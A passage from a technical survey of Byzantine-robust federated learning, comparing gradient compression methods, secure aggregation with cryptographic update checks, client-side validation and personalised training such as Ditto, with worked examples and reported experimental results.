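Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which they describe as the previous state of the art. *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Byz-DASHA-PAGE, in which each client compresses the change in its gradient since the last round, with a correction for earlier compression errors. These changes shrink as training converges, and so does the compression noise. An earlier method, Byz-VR-MARINA, required clients to send uncompressed updates occasionally.

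Byz-DASHA-PAGE needs more memory, because each client stores four vectors the size of the model, compared with two for RoSDHB. Its proof also needs an extra assumption that limits how differently honest clients' gradients can change as the model moves. In the case most favourable to Byz-DASHA-PAGE, Gupta and colleagues give its bound as

$$\frac{1}{1-2\kappa B^2}\left(\frac{1+4(\alpha-1)(n^{-1/2}+\sqrt\kappa)}{T}+\kappa G^2\right)$$

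More of the compression noise cancels out as the number of clients, *n*, grows, because clients choose their values independently. If *B* is zero, this bound is better than RoSDHB's whenever $1/\sqrt n+\sqrt\kappa$ is below 1/4. With the best possible κ, 1,000 clients meet this condition if at most 43 are malicious, while 16 or fewer clients never meet it.

This comparison leaves out constant factors, which are much larger in the RoSDHB theorem. In a large system with few attackers, the older method therefore has the stronger guarantee if its extra assumption holds. The experiments did not test such a system.

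### How much communication RoSDHB saved

Gupta and colleagues used ten honest clients and up to nine malicious ones. The server combined updates with the trimmed mean. For MNIST, they trained a network with about 12,000 parameters for 250 rounds, with each client using all its data in every round. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network with 11 million parameters for 300 rounds on batches of 128 images.

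When clients sent a tenth of their values or fewer, RoSDHB reached more than 92.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with about 88.5% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB reached above 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. The gap widened when clients' data differed more. With one malicious client and a tenth of the values sent, RoSDHB reached 93.7% on very uneven MNIST data, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached 71.9%.

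The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach 85% accuracy on MNIST, and how many fewer values each client sent in total under RoSDHB:

| Share of values sent | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, 1 malicious | RoSDHB, 1 malicious | Saving | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, 3 malicious | RoSDHB, 3 malicious | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 161 | 81 | 50% | 193 | 134 | 31% |
| 10% | 117 | 21 | 82% | 185 | 33 | 82% |
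| 30% | 109 | 12 | 89% | 192 | 21 | 89% |
| 50% | 95 | 11 | 89% | 117 | 18 | 84% |
| 100% | 20 | 11 | 46% | 35 | 18 | 48% |

The savings do not include positions, which only Byz-DASHA-PAGE clients must send. But RoSDHB needed about half as many rounds even without compression, so its advantage does not come entirely from handling compression better.

Comparing RoSDHB with and without compression gives a fairer measure of what compression achieves. With one malicious client, each client sent about 125,000 values in total without compression and 24,000 when it sent 10% of the values each round. Sending only 5% raised the total to 48,000, because training took four times as many rounds as at 10%. Beyond some point, stronger compression therefore increases total communication.

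On CIFAR-10, with half the values sent and one malicious client, RoSDHB reached 40% accuracy in 26 rounds, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE took 139. To reach that accuracy, each client sent 145 million values under RoSDHB, 82% fewer than the 798 million under Byz-DASHA-PAGE. With three malicious clients, the reduction fell to 57%. The 40% target is low, but Byz-DASHA-PAGE never reached 44% with three malicious clients.

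In the experiments, the two effects also multiplied. On MNIST, going from one to three malicious clients added about 8 rounds without compression and 53 rounds when clients sent 5% of their values, but the proportional increase was between 62% and 75% at every compression ratio. On CIFAR-10, the proportional increase grew with compression, from a factor of 2.4 when clients sent three-quarters of their values to 3.4 when they sent a quarter. These increases are larger than the theorem's formula can explain while its condition on κ*B*² holds, so the bound is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

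### Top-*k* selection and running totals

Rammal and colleagues also developed Byz-EF21, the first provably robust method with error feedback. Its remaining error is proportional to κ + √κ, while uncompressed training can achieve κ, so the error is 11 times as large when κ is 0.01. Li, Liu and Yi (2026) brought the error back to the order of κ*G*² in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*. Each client averages its gradients over time, averages the result over time again, and then compresses it. The second averaging roughly halves the remaining noise when both averages change slowly, and clients can use small batches of data. However, the proof assumes that *B* is zero.

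Error feedback gives attackers another opening, because the server adds each message to a running copy of the client's gradient. A server that limits the length of each message to 1 could still hold a copy of length 100 after 100 malicious messages. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) limits the length of the running copy instead. Each client keeps its own model and pulls the shared model towards it with a force up to a fixed maximum. The server shortens any running copy that exceeds this maximum. Malicious clients then have limited influence whatever they send, and the proof does not require an honest majority.

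A lower maximum gives attackers less influence, but it can also move the shared model away from the honest clients' best model. The remaining error from attackers grows with the square of their number and does not depend on the compression method. The proof covers only problems with a single best solution, which excludes most neural networks.

In Dong's experiments, compression improved accuracy under attack. Ten honest clients and two malicious ones trained a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters. The malicious clients moved their updates as far as they could from the honest average without being further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates were from each other. The compressed versions of Dong's method sent about a tenth of the values:

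| What clients send | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full updates | 88.7% | 86.0% | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Shared mask, partly random | 88.6% | 88.5% | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Each client's own largest values | 88.7% | 87.3% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Shared mask, fully random | 88.3% | 88.3% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

The attackers had the same information in each test, but their updates had to fit what the server would accept, so sparse updates may have weakened the attack. The results still show that compression does not have to make a system more vulnerable if the server limits each client's total influence. Without such a limit, a compressed method related to the one by Li, Liu and Yi had the highest accuracy on MNIST when there was no attack (89.7%), but its accuracy fell to 81.4% under attack.

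Attackers can also influence which values a shared mask includes. In the partly random version, clients report the positions of their largest differences, and the server uses these reports to choose most of the mask. It adds some random positions after receiving the reports. In a smaller test under the same attack, MNIST accuracy was 86.8% with these random positions and 83.1% without them. Removing error feedback reduced accuracy to 36.0%.

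### Sign-based voting

A client can compress its update much further by sending only the sign of each value. For each parameter, the server counts the positive and negative votes and moves the model a fixed distance in the direction of the majority. An update for the 11-million-parameter model then takes 1.4 MB. A malicious client gains nothing by sending huge values because it has only one vote per parameter.

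Voting discards the size of each client's gradient, so when clients differ, the server can move the model the wrong way even without an attack. For example, if three honest clients have gradients of −1, −1 and 8 for some parameter, their average is 2 but the majority is negative. With an odd number of clients, the majority sign is the sign of the median, so voting has the median's bias against minorities. Gupta and colleagues point out that the guarantee for majority voting requires all honest gradients to follow the same single-peaked distribution. This assumption is reasonable when one company spreads its data evenly over many machines, but not when hospitals treat different patients.

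### Redundant computation

Another approach is to make honest updates more alike before compressing them. In Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, the server divides the training data into *N* blocks and gives every device a copy of all of them. In each round a device computes the gradients for *s* blocks, averages them, compresses the result and sends it. Different devices work on overlapping sets of blocks, so their averages are closer together than the gradients of single blocks. If the gradients of the blocks have a variance of at most β², the expected squared distance between a device's average and the overall average, before compression, is at most

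$$\frac{N-s}{s(N-1)}\,\beta^2$$

With 100 blocks, computing three per device reduces this limit to a third of β², and computing 20 reduces it to 4% of β². If every device computes all 100, honest devices agree exactly and an attack has no lasting effect, but there is no longer any reason to divide the work. With compression, the proven limit on the final error stays above zero even when every device computes every block.

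An earlier method, DRACO, completely removes the effect of malicious devices. In a test with 20 malicious devices out of 100, it required each device to compute 41 gradients per round. The new method came close to DRACO's result with 20 gradients per device, which is 20 times the work of ordinary training. DRACO does not work with compressed updates. In a separate test of the new method's compressed version, 30 devices were malicious, and each device computed three gradients and sent 30 of 100 values. The compressed version reached a lower training loss than the same robust rules did without redundant computation. Li, Allouah and colleagues call the extra work negligible, although each device does three times as much as in ordinary training.

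Both tests used linear regression with 100 examples and 100 parameters, so they provide little evidence about how the method would perform on large neural networks. The method also requires everyone to have the same data, so it could suit volunteers training on public data but not hospitals or phone users who cannot share theirs.

### Combining compression with privacy

*FED-DPROC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025) combines compression, robust aggregation and differential privacy. Each client clips its gradients, adds random noise and averages the result over time. It then multiplies this average by a random matrix that reduces it from *d* values to *k*. The server applies a robust rule to the compressed updates and expands only the final result back to *d* values.

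The random matrix approximately preserves the distances between updates, which rules such as Krum use. If it changes distances by at most 10%, the rule's κ rises by up to 46%. Expanding the result adds a second error, whose expected square can be up to *c**d*/*k* times the squared length of the honest average, where *c* is a constant between 1 and 3. Compression therefore preserves the server's ability to compare clients better than it preserves the update itself.

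Xia and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 15 clients, three of them malicious. With the trimmed mean, accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks was 56.1% at a compression ratio of 10 and 54.2% at a ratio of 50. Plain averaging without an attack reached 63.8% and 61.7% at the same ratios. Top-*k* selection at a ratio of 10 did worse, with 59.6% under plain averaging without an attack and 47.6% under the worst attack. This was a drop of 12 points, compared with less than 8 for the random matrix. The description of the top-*k* version does not mention error feedback, which might have narrowed the gap.

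The CIFAR-10 tests provided almost no formal privacy, because the privacy parameter ε was above 300. On Fashion-MNIST, Xia and colleagues also added enough noise to lower ε to 4.5. Without an attack, this reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 75.8%. With the trimmed mean, accuracy was between 72.9% and 74.7% under five of the attacks. It fell to 60.3% when malicious clients trained on false labels, although the same attack had reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point when there was little noise.

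## The cost of checking updates that the server may not see

Compression gives the server an approximate copy of each update, while secure aggregation gives it only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation therefore keeps each client's update private from the server, but it also rules out most of the defences described so far, which compare individual clients. Researchers have found several ways to check hidden updates, but these take extra bandwidth or computing time, or require clients to trust another party.

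### How secure aggregation works

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol designed at Google for training phone keyboard models. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 4, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 117 becomes 17.

1. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which the server does not know. A and B agree on 30, A and C on 50, and B and C on 45.
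2. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. A sends 5 + 30 + 50 = 85. B sends 8 − 30 + 45 = 23. C sends 4 − 50 − 45 = −91, which wraps round to 9.
3. The server adds the three numbers and gets 117, or 17 after wrapping. This is the correct sum of 5, 8 and 4.

The masks cancel because each one is added to the sum once and subtracted once. A single masked value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing.

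Phones often lose their connection partway through. If A disappears after the first step, the server receives 23 + 9 = 32, although B and C's true values add up to 12. To prepare for this, the clients use secret sharing, in which each client splits its secrets into shares in advance and gives one to every other client. A set number of shares is enough to recover a secret, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. B and C can use their shares to help the server recover A's masks of 30 and 50. Adding these to 32 gives 112, which wraps to 12.

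This recovery step creates a new risk. If A was only slow and its 85 arrives later, the server can subtract the 80 it has just recovered and read A's value. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and shares that as well. If A's private mask is 70, it sends 55 instead of 85. The server may ask for a client's pairwise masks if the client dropped out, or for its private mask if it finished, but honest clients never reveal both.

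The number of shares needed depends on how much clients trust the server. It must be more than half the number of clients if the server follows the protocol, two-thirds if the server might lie about who dropped out, and four-fifths if it can also read some clients' memory. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol can keep updates private from an attacker who controls a third of the devices and sees everything on the server.

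Real updates contain millions of values, so each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed and expands it into a mask of the right length. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from leaving room for the sum, because adding 1,024 16-bit numbers can produce a 26-bit result. Computing time can be a bigger problem than the extra data. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks as a major bottleneck when there are many clients.

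### Why most robust rules stop working

In the example, the server sees 85, 23 and 9. Their median is 23, which is unrelated to the true median of 5. If A changes its value from 5 to 60, the server sees 40 from A and a total of 72, and neither number looks suspicious. A can move the total to any value, as it can with plain averaging.

Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust all fail when the server cannot see individual updates. Even norm clipping becomes unreliable, because the server has to ask clients to clip their own updates, and a malicious client can ignore the request. A client can also ruin the sum by using masks that do not cancel. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original secure aggregation protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result when clients cheat.

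A simple compromise is to run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule, such as the median, to the group averages, much like bucketing. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious. With random groups of ten, only about 33% of groups would have no malicious member, so most of the averages would be contaminated. With groups of three, about 73% would be clean, but each client's update would be hidden among only three.

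### Measuring distances between hidden updates

So, Güler and Avestimehr (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, showed how a server can run a version of Krum without seeing the updates. Their system, BREA, uses the mathematics of secret sharing. Suppose A hides its value of 5 in the formula 5 + 3θ, and B hides its value of 8 in 8 + θ. Each client receives the results for a different θ:

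| θ | Share of A's value | Share of B's value | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 9 |

The squared differences all lie on the curve 4θ² − 12θ + 9. Three points determine this curve, and its value at θ = 0 is 9, the true squared distance between 5 and 8. The server can therefore calculate the distance from the clients' answers without learning either value. BREA does the same for whole updates, using wrap-around arithmetic.

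After finding the distance between every pair of updates, the server chooses a set of updates that are close together. The clients add up their shares of the chosen updates, and the server recovers only the sum. An error-correcting code repairs the result if some clients send false answers.

The server learns all the distances, which ordinary secure aggregation would hide. BREA's privacy analysis also excludes collusion between the server and clients. It guarantees a correct result when

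$$N\ge 2A+1+\max(m+2,\;D+2T)$$

where *N* is the number of clients, *A* the number of malicious ones, *D* the number that drop out, *T* the number that might pool their shares to spy on others, and *m* the number of updates the server selects. So and colleagues tested 40 clients with *A* = 12, *T* = 7 and *m* = 13. These settings leave room for only one dropout, which is few for a network of phones.

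On MNIST, BREA was about as accurate with 12 malicious clients as federated averaging was with none. However, the attackers sent random numbers, which are easy to recognise. BREA's proof, like Krum's, also assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution. An attacker can get past BREA, as it can ordinary Krum, by sending an update close to the honest ones.

BREA's main overhead comes from each client sending every other client a share as long as its whole update. Each client's computing time grows with the square of the number of clients. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) instead partitions each update and works with shares of the partitions. It adds a second round of sharing so that the server learns only the distances between whole updates.

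### Proving that an update is within bounds

Alternatively, each client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update follows a rule. The server can check the proof without learning anything else about the update.

In Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, a client first commits to each value in its update. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and the server can add commitments to obtain the sum. The client then proves either that each value is within a range or that the update's length is below a limit. The second proof must also limit each value because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrap at 100, for example, 10 squared becomes 0, so a value of 10 would seem to add nothing to the length.

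The right limit on update length changes during training because honest updates get shorter. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median of the lengths clients report. A minority of false reports cannot move the median outside the range of the honest ones, but the server learns each client's reported length.

Limiting the length of each client's update stops some serious attacks. In tests without a limit, a single malicious client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for handwritten digits or by 100 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The limit prevented this, and it also stopped an attacker who took part in every round from making the model read ordinary sevens as ones or classify green cars as birds.

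The limit did not stop backdoors that affect rare inputs. An attacker present in every round made the model misread sevens written in the European style, reaching 50% success after 75 rounds. A similar attack on photographs of Southwest Airlines planes took 500 rounds. Honest clients had few such examples, so their updates did little to correct the model. An attacker could achieve much of this by training normally on mislabelled data, which produces an update of ordinary size. The limit also became less effective as the number of attackers grew. In the digit task, even the backdoor for ordinary sevens succeeded more than half the time when attackers made up 26.7% of the clients in each round.

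Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely in very large systems, because an attacker would have to control more than 1% of all devices to be selected so regularly. That argument does not apply to a small consortium.

The proofs are expensive. These are the costs for one client with 262,000 parameters:

| | Limit on each value | Limit on overall length |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | 51 MB | 75 MB |
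| Upload compared with an unprotected update | 48 times | 72 times |
| Proof time, fast machine | 154 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Proof time, slow machine | 477 seconds | 514 seconds |

The server needs another 19 to 20 seconds to check each client's proofs. It can save time by checking a random sample of values, which it chooses after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the values in a malicious update are too large and the server checks about 3,700 of the 262,000, the chance of missing them all is one in 100 million. Sampling cut proof time on the fast machine from 154 to 9 seconds, but hardly affected the upload. It works only for limits on individual values, because one unchecked value could wrap round and falsify the total length.

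Compression reduces both traffic and the time each round takes. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a model of 273,000 parameters, clients trained only 40,000 values, from which the server reconstructed the full update. When the check was a limit on length, compression cut traffic from 36 times that of ordinary secure aggregation to 5 times. A round took 208 seconds instead of an estimated 2,250, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

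### Checking more than size

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server enforce any public rule that can be written as additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update follows the rule, into shares for the other clients, who check the proof together under the server's supervision. The server corrects false answers with an error-correcting code and removes invalid updates before the clients calculate the sum. This works only if fewer than about a third of clients are malicious (at most 32 out of 100). Clients do not have to trust the server with their privacy, but the result is guaranteed to be correct only if the server is honest.

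In one test with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a model on MNIST to the same accuracy as a system that was not under attack. Each iteration took 2.4 seconds. But a client's traffic and computing time grow in proportion to the product of the number of clients, the number of malicious clients and the length of the update.

These proofs check each update separately, so they do not directly support a median or Krum, which compare clients' updates with each other. They can compare an update with a public reference, as in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), where each client proves that its model is close enough to the server's reference model in both distance and direction. The client needs the reference and the thresholds to make the proof, so an attacker knows exactly how far its model can differ from the reference and still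 pass. If the minimum cosine were 0.5, for example, the attacker could submit a model pointing 60 degrees away from the reference.

RiseFL, another proof-based system, reduces the computation needed for a proof by testing an update's length through random combinations of its values. However, an attacker can still send any harmful update that is short enough to pass the test.

### Continuing when someone cheats

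Some protocols can detect cheating but cannot remove the client responsible. In RoFL, if the masks do not cancel, the server abandons the round and tries again with other clients, so a malicious client can waste everyone's time whenever the server selects it.

ACORN has one version that stops when it detects cheating and a more robust one that removes the cheating clients. *OLYMPIA* (2023) explains that ACORN saves work by having each client share masks with only some of the others, and combines this with zero-knowledge proofs about the updates. According to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), the more robust version takes 9 to 13 exchanges of messages for 1,000 clients. The server has to wait for slow clients in each exchange, so if it waits 30 seconds every time, 13 exchanges take six and a half minutes.

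Armadillo needs only three exchanges. Clients encrypt their updates, and the server adds the encrypted updates. A selected group of clients then helps the server recover the sum of the encryption keys, which are much shorter than the updates. Clients prove that they did these calculations correctly. Armadillo takes about 1.6 times as much computation on each client as ACORN but finishes up to 8.9 times as fast overall. Malicious clients can influence the result only by choosing false updates within the permitted range. The tests assumed that at most 5% of clients were malicious and at most 5% dropped out.

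Researchers disagree about how much clients must trust the server in these systems. Lycklama and colleagues say that RoFL protects privacy even from a server that breaks the protocol. Ma and colleagues object that nobody has proved this for protocols like RoFL once they include checks on updates. Their own proof covers only a server that follows the protocol while trying to learn more than it should.

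### Dividing trust between two servers

Checks take much less work if clients can rely on two servers that do not collude. A client could split the value 5 into 37 and 68, which add up to 105, or 5 if the count restarts at 0 after 99. Each server receives one of the two numbers, which reveals nothing about the value on its own. The servers can then work together to check the updates and add them up. ELSA, for example, uses two servers to limit the length of each client's update, but an attacker can still do harm with a short update.

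Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, use two servers to run FLTrust on hidden updates. Each client adds a mask *r* to its update *g* and sends the result to the first server. The second server knows the mask and has a small trusted dataset, from which it calculates a reference update. To score a client, it needs the length of the client's update and the angle between that update and the reference. The angle requires only ordinary arithmetic once the length is known. The length comes from the identity

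$$\|g\|^2=\|g+r\|^2+\|r\|^2-2(g+r)\cdot r$$

The last term combines information from both servers, so they calculate it with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. To reduce the computation, the first server multiplies each masked update by a random matrix, which leaves far fewer values but roughly preserves the update's magnitude. For a model with 11.2 million parameters, this leaves about 1,120 values to process under encryption. The final average still uses the full updates, so the compression affects only the check.

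Compared with the uncompressed version, computing time fell by a factor of 25 to 35, and traffic between the servers by a factor of about 17. The reduction in traffic is limited because the second server must still send a full-length sum of the masks. With *n* clients in a round, *d* parameters and *k* values after compression, traffic between the servers falls from 2*dn* + 4*n* + *d* units to 2*kn* + 4*n* + *d*. With ten clients and *k* at 1% of *d*, it falls by a factor of 17.5, and even extreme compression could not raise that factor above about 21.

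Qin and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with up to 40% of clients malicious. Accuracy stayed stable under every attack they tried, as it did with unencrypted FLTrust. Most of the other methods lost a lot of accuracy under at least one attack. Attackers can still send harmful updates that point roughly the same way as the reference.

If the two servers colluded, they could expose every client's update, because one has the masked updates and the other has the masks. The second server also learns the length and angle of each update. The experiments may underestimate the computing time that strong encryption needs, because they appear to use a key based on a 512-bit number. Researchers factored a number of that size in 1999, so a real system would need longer keys, which take more time to compute with.

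### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. They can also sign a statement that identifies the program, so clients can check which program is running before they send anything (remote attestation). Clients encrypt their updates for the program, which can apply any aggregation rule, including the median or FLTrust, and release only the new model. Each client uploads a normal encrypted update and doesn't have to generate a proof.

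Clients that rely on trusted hardware must trust the chip's manufacturer and the program's authors. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. Attackers can still exploit any weakness in the aggregation rule. Bonawitz and colleagues suggested using trusted hardware only for the initial exchange of keys, when a dishonest server could otherwise impersonate clients to one another.

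### What the checks would cost for a larger model

The reported tests used models of different sizes, so their costs are hard to compare directly. The following rough estimates are for the model with 11 million parameters from the previous section, whose full update is 44 MB:

| Method | Upload per client and round | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44 MB | 32-bit values |
| Secure aggregation | 36 MB | 16-bit values, 1,024 clients |
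| Two servers with compressed checks | 88 MB | 64-bit masked values |
| BREA | 1.7 GB | Update shares for 39 other clients |
| RoFL, limit on each value | 2.1 GB | Reported traffic scaled up by 42 |
| RoFL, limit on length | 3.1 GB | Reported traffic scaled up by 42 |
| EIFFeL | 4.4 GB | Update shares for 99 other clients, 32 bits per value |

The figures for BREA and EIFFeL leave out the extra data that clients need to check the shares. At the same scale, RoFL's proof of length would take almost two hours on the fast machine and six on the slow one. Secure aggregation alone adds little overhead, but most ways of checking the updates it hides would be impractical for a model this size unless clients compressed their updates first.

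### Asking other clients to test the model

The server can also ask clients to test the combined model on their own data. In BaFFLe, randomly chosen clients compare the new model's errors on each class with those of earlier models, and the server rejects the new model if enough clients vote against it. This works with secure aggregation because the server doesn't need to see individual updates. FLShield also uses clients as validators, but they test several candidate models built from different updates, which helps the server decide which updates to keep.

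Testing several candidate models uses a lot of bandwidth. A validator that receives ten candidates of 44 MB each downloads 440 MB per round, which takes more than seven minutes at 1 MB per second. A server with 20 such validators would send 8.8 GB per round. Testing only one new model uses far less bandwidth, but validators may also need earlier models for comparison.

Clients must trust that most validators answer honestly, because a malicious validator can approve a poisoned model or reject a good one. Honest validators may also miss a backdoor if their data contain no examples of the trigger.

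### Storing each client's history

FLDetector and FedRecover need no extra messages for their basic predictions, but they require the server to store past updates. To spot suspicious clients, FLDetector predicts client *i*'s next update from its previous one:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+H^t(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t-w_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the shared model. $H^t$ estimates how much such a change affects an honest client's update, based on recent rounds. Suppose a client last sent 2.0 for some parameter, the shared model has since moved by −0.1, and the estimated effect is 5. The server predicts 2.0 + 5 × (−0.1) = 1.5. A client that sends 1.4 is much closer to this prediction than one that sends −3.

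FedRecover uses a similar formula to repair a model after an attack. It estimates each honest client's new update by adjusting the stored one for the difference between the old model and the repaired one. Errors in these estimates build up, so the server still needs some exact updates. If 300 rounds of retraining needed exact updates in only 30, each client would upload 1.3 GB instead of 13 GB.

Storage could be a serious obstacle. With 100 clients and 44 MB updates, FLDetector would need 44 GB to store ten rounds of history, and FedRecover would need about 1.3 TB for 300 rounds. Both methods also need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Keeping a long record of these updates would increase the harm from a data breach. Khan and colleagues found that neither method suits cross-device systems.

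### What operators use

Ma and colleagues described a single server as the de facto standard in real deployments in 2025. An organisation that runs two servers itself can rarely keep them truly separate, and hiring an outside operator adds engineering work and risk. Companies in the field told Lycklama and colleagues much the same, and some had struggled to set up a two-server system even with a non-profit running one of the servers.

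Not every federated learning system uses secure aggregation. In their 2026 survey, Raj P V and colleagues still list inspecting individual updates as something a dishonest server can do without it. Operators without secure aggregation can use ordinary robust aggregation rules, but their clients must trust them with the individual updates.

The evidence for the cryptographic checks comes from prototypes. BREA's main test involved 40 clients, RoFL's 48 and EIFFeL's 100, while Qin and colleagues used ten in each round. A cross-device system may use thousands. RoFL's simulated clients also ran on four data-centre computers with almost no network delay, so the reported times don't include delays from slow phone connections.

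A limit on the size of updates is probably the most practical of these checks for a single-server system, because it needs neither a trusted dataset nor comparisons between clients. In RoFL's largest test, which used a text model with 818,000 parameters, rounds with random checks of individual values took only about 1.3 times as long as rounds of ordinary secure aggregation. But they generated about 25 times as much traffic, which could make even this check impractical for phones on mobile data.

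## What counts as a correct model when every client has its own

Robust aggregation rules, contribution scores and checks on hidden updates work best when honest clients want the same model, but many want different ones. Two hospitals with different scanners may need different diagnostic models, and two phone users may want different words suggested after the same sentence. Personalised federated learning gives each client its own model while still drawing on what other clients have learned. A client that relies less on the shared model suffers less when someone poisons it, so some researchers propose personalisation as a defence. But when the correct model differs between clients, it is less clear what a successful defence would achieve.

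### What each method still shares

Zhang, Elsayed and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Personalization on a Seesaw*, place personalisation methods on a scale of cooperation. At 0%, every client trains alone. At 100%, all clients use one model trained by federated averaging. Each method has a setting that moves clients along this scale, and each leaves something for an attacker to corrupt:

| Method | How a client gets its model | Setting | What an attacker can still affect |
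|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished shared model further on its own data | Number of extra steps | The starting point |
| Shared body, private final layers | Trains the early layers with others and the last ones alone | Number of shared layers | The features that all clients' final layers use |
| Penalty for distance | Trains its own model but pays a penalty for straying from the shared one | Size of the penalty | The point towards which the penalty pulls |
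| Clustering | Shares a model only with a group of similar clients | Number of groups | The model of any group the attacker can join |
| Weighted mixing | Receives its own weighted average of clients' models | The weights | The model of any client that gives the attacker a high weight |

Clustering can isolate attackers if they end up in a group of their own, but it can also concentrate them among fewer honest clients. Five malicious clients among 100 are 5% of the total, but if all five join a group of ten honest clients, they make up a third of that group.

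### Ditto and the pull of the shared model

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed the best-known penalty method. The clients train a shared model $w^*$ in the usual way. Each client *k* also trains a personal model $v_k$, which it never sends to the server, by minimising

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_k-w^*\|^2$$

Here $F_k$ is the model's error on the client's own data and λ is the penalty weight. If λ is zero, the client trains alone. As λ grows, the personal model approaches the shared one. Ditto requires no more communication than ordinary federated learning, but the client has to do extra training and store its personal model between rounds.

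Suppose a model has one parameter and the best value for a particular client is 1.0. The client's small sample suggests 1.4. If $F_k(v)$ is ½(*v* − 1.4)², the solution is (1.4 + λ*w*\*)/(1 + λ), which gives these results:

| Penalty weight | Honest shared model at 0.8 | Poisoned shared model at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training alone) | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

With a weight of 1, the honest shared model corrects most of the client's sampling error, but the poisoned one leaves the client much worse off than if it had trained alone. With a weight of 0.1, neither model affects the client much. In general, with a weight of λ, a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of any shift in the shared model reaches the client, which is half at a weight of 1 and one eleventh at 0.1.

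The penalty reduces the damage by a constant factor but does not cap it. If the attacker moves the shared model to 100, even a weight of 0.1 takes the client's model to 10.4. A penalty on plain distance would cap the damage. A penalty of 0.3 times |*v* − *w*\*| also gives 1.1 when the shared model is honest, and no poisoned model could push the client's model above 1.7. Similarly, *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that methods that pull separate estimates towards a common prototype can tolerate contaminated data in some of the tasks.

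Li, Hu and colleagues derived the best penalty weight for a one-parameter problem like this one. Let $s^2$ be the variance of a client's sampling error, τ² the variance of honest clients' true values, and $\tau_a^2$ the larger variance of malicious clients' values. With *K* clients, $K_a$ of them malicious, the best weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{K s^2}{K\tau^2+\frac{K_a}{K-1}(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)}$$

With ten clients, $s^2$ = 0.16 and τ² = 0.04, the best weight is 4 when all clients are honest. If three clients are malicious and $\tau_a^2$ is 4, the best weight falls to 0.93. The formula assumes that malicious values scatter randomly around the same centre as honest ones, so it does not cover attackers who all push towards 3.0.

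In the experiments, some malicious clients trained on false labels and others scaled up their updates to dominate the average. The table gives the average accuracy of honest clients:

| Dataset and attack | One shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% send scaled updates | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| FEMNIST, no attack | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
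| FEMNIST, 50% use false labels | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| FEMNIST, 20% send scaled updates | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

Ditto kept most of the benefit of sharing under the weaker attack. Under the stronger one, it did slightly worse than training alone, as the worked example suggests. Li, Hu and colleagues also assumed that each client could tell whether an attack was strong, which real clients might not be able to do. If the attack was strong, the client chose from smaller penalty weights, using its own validation data where it had enough.

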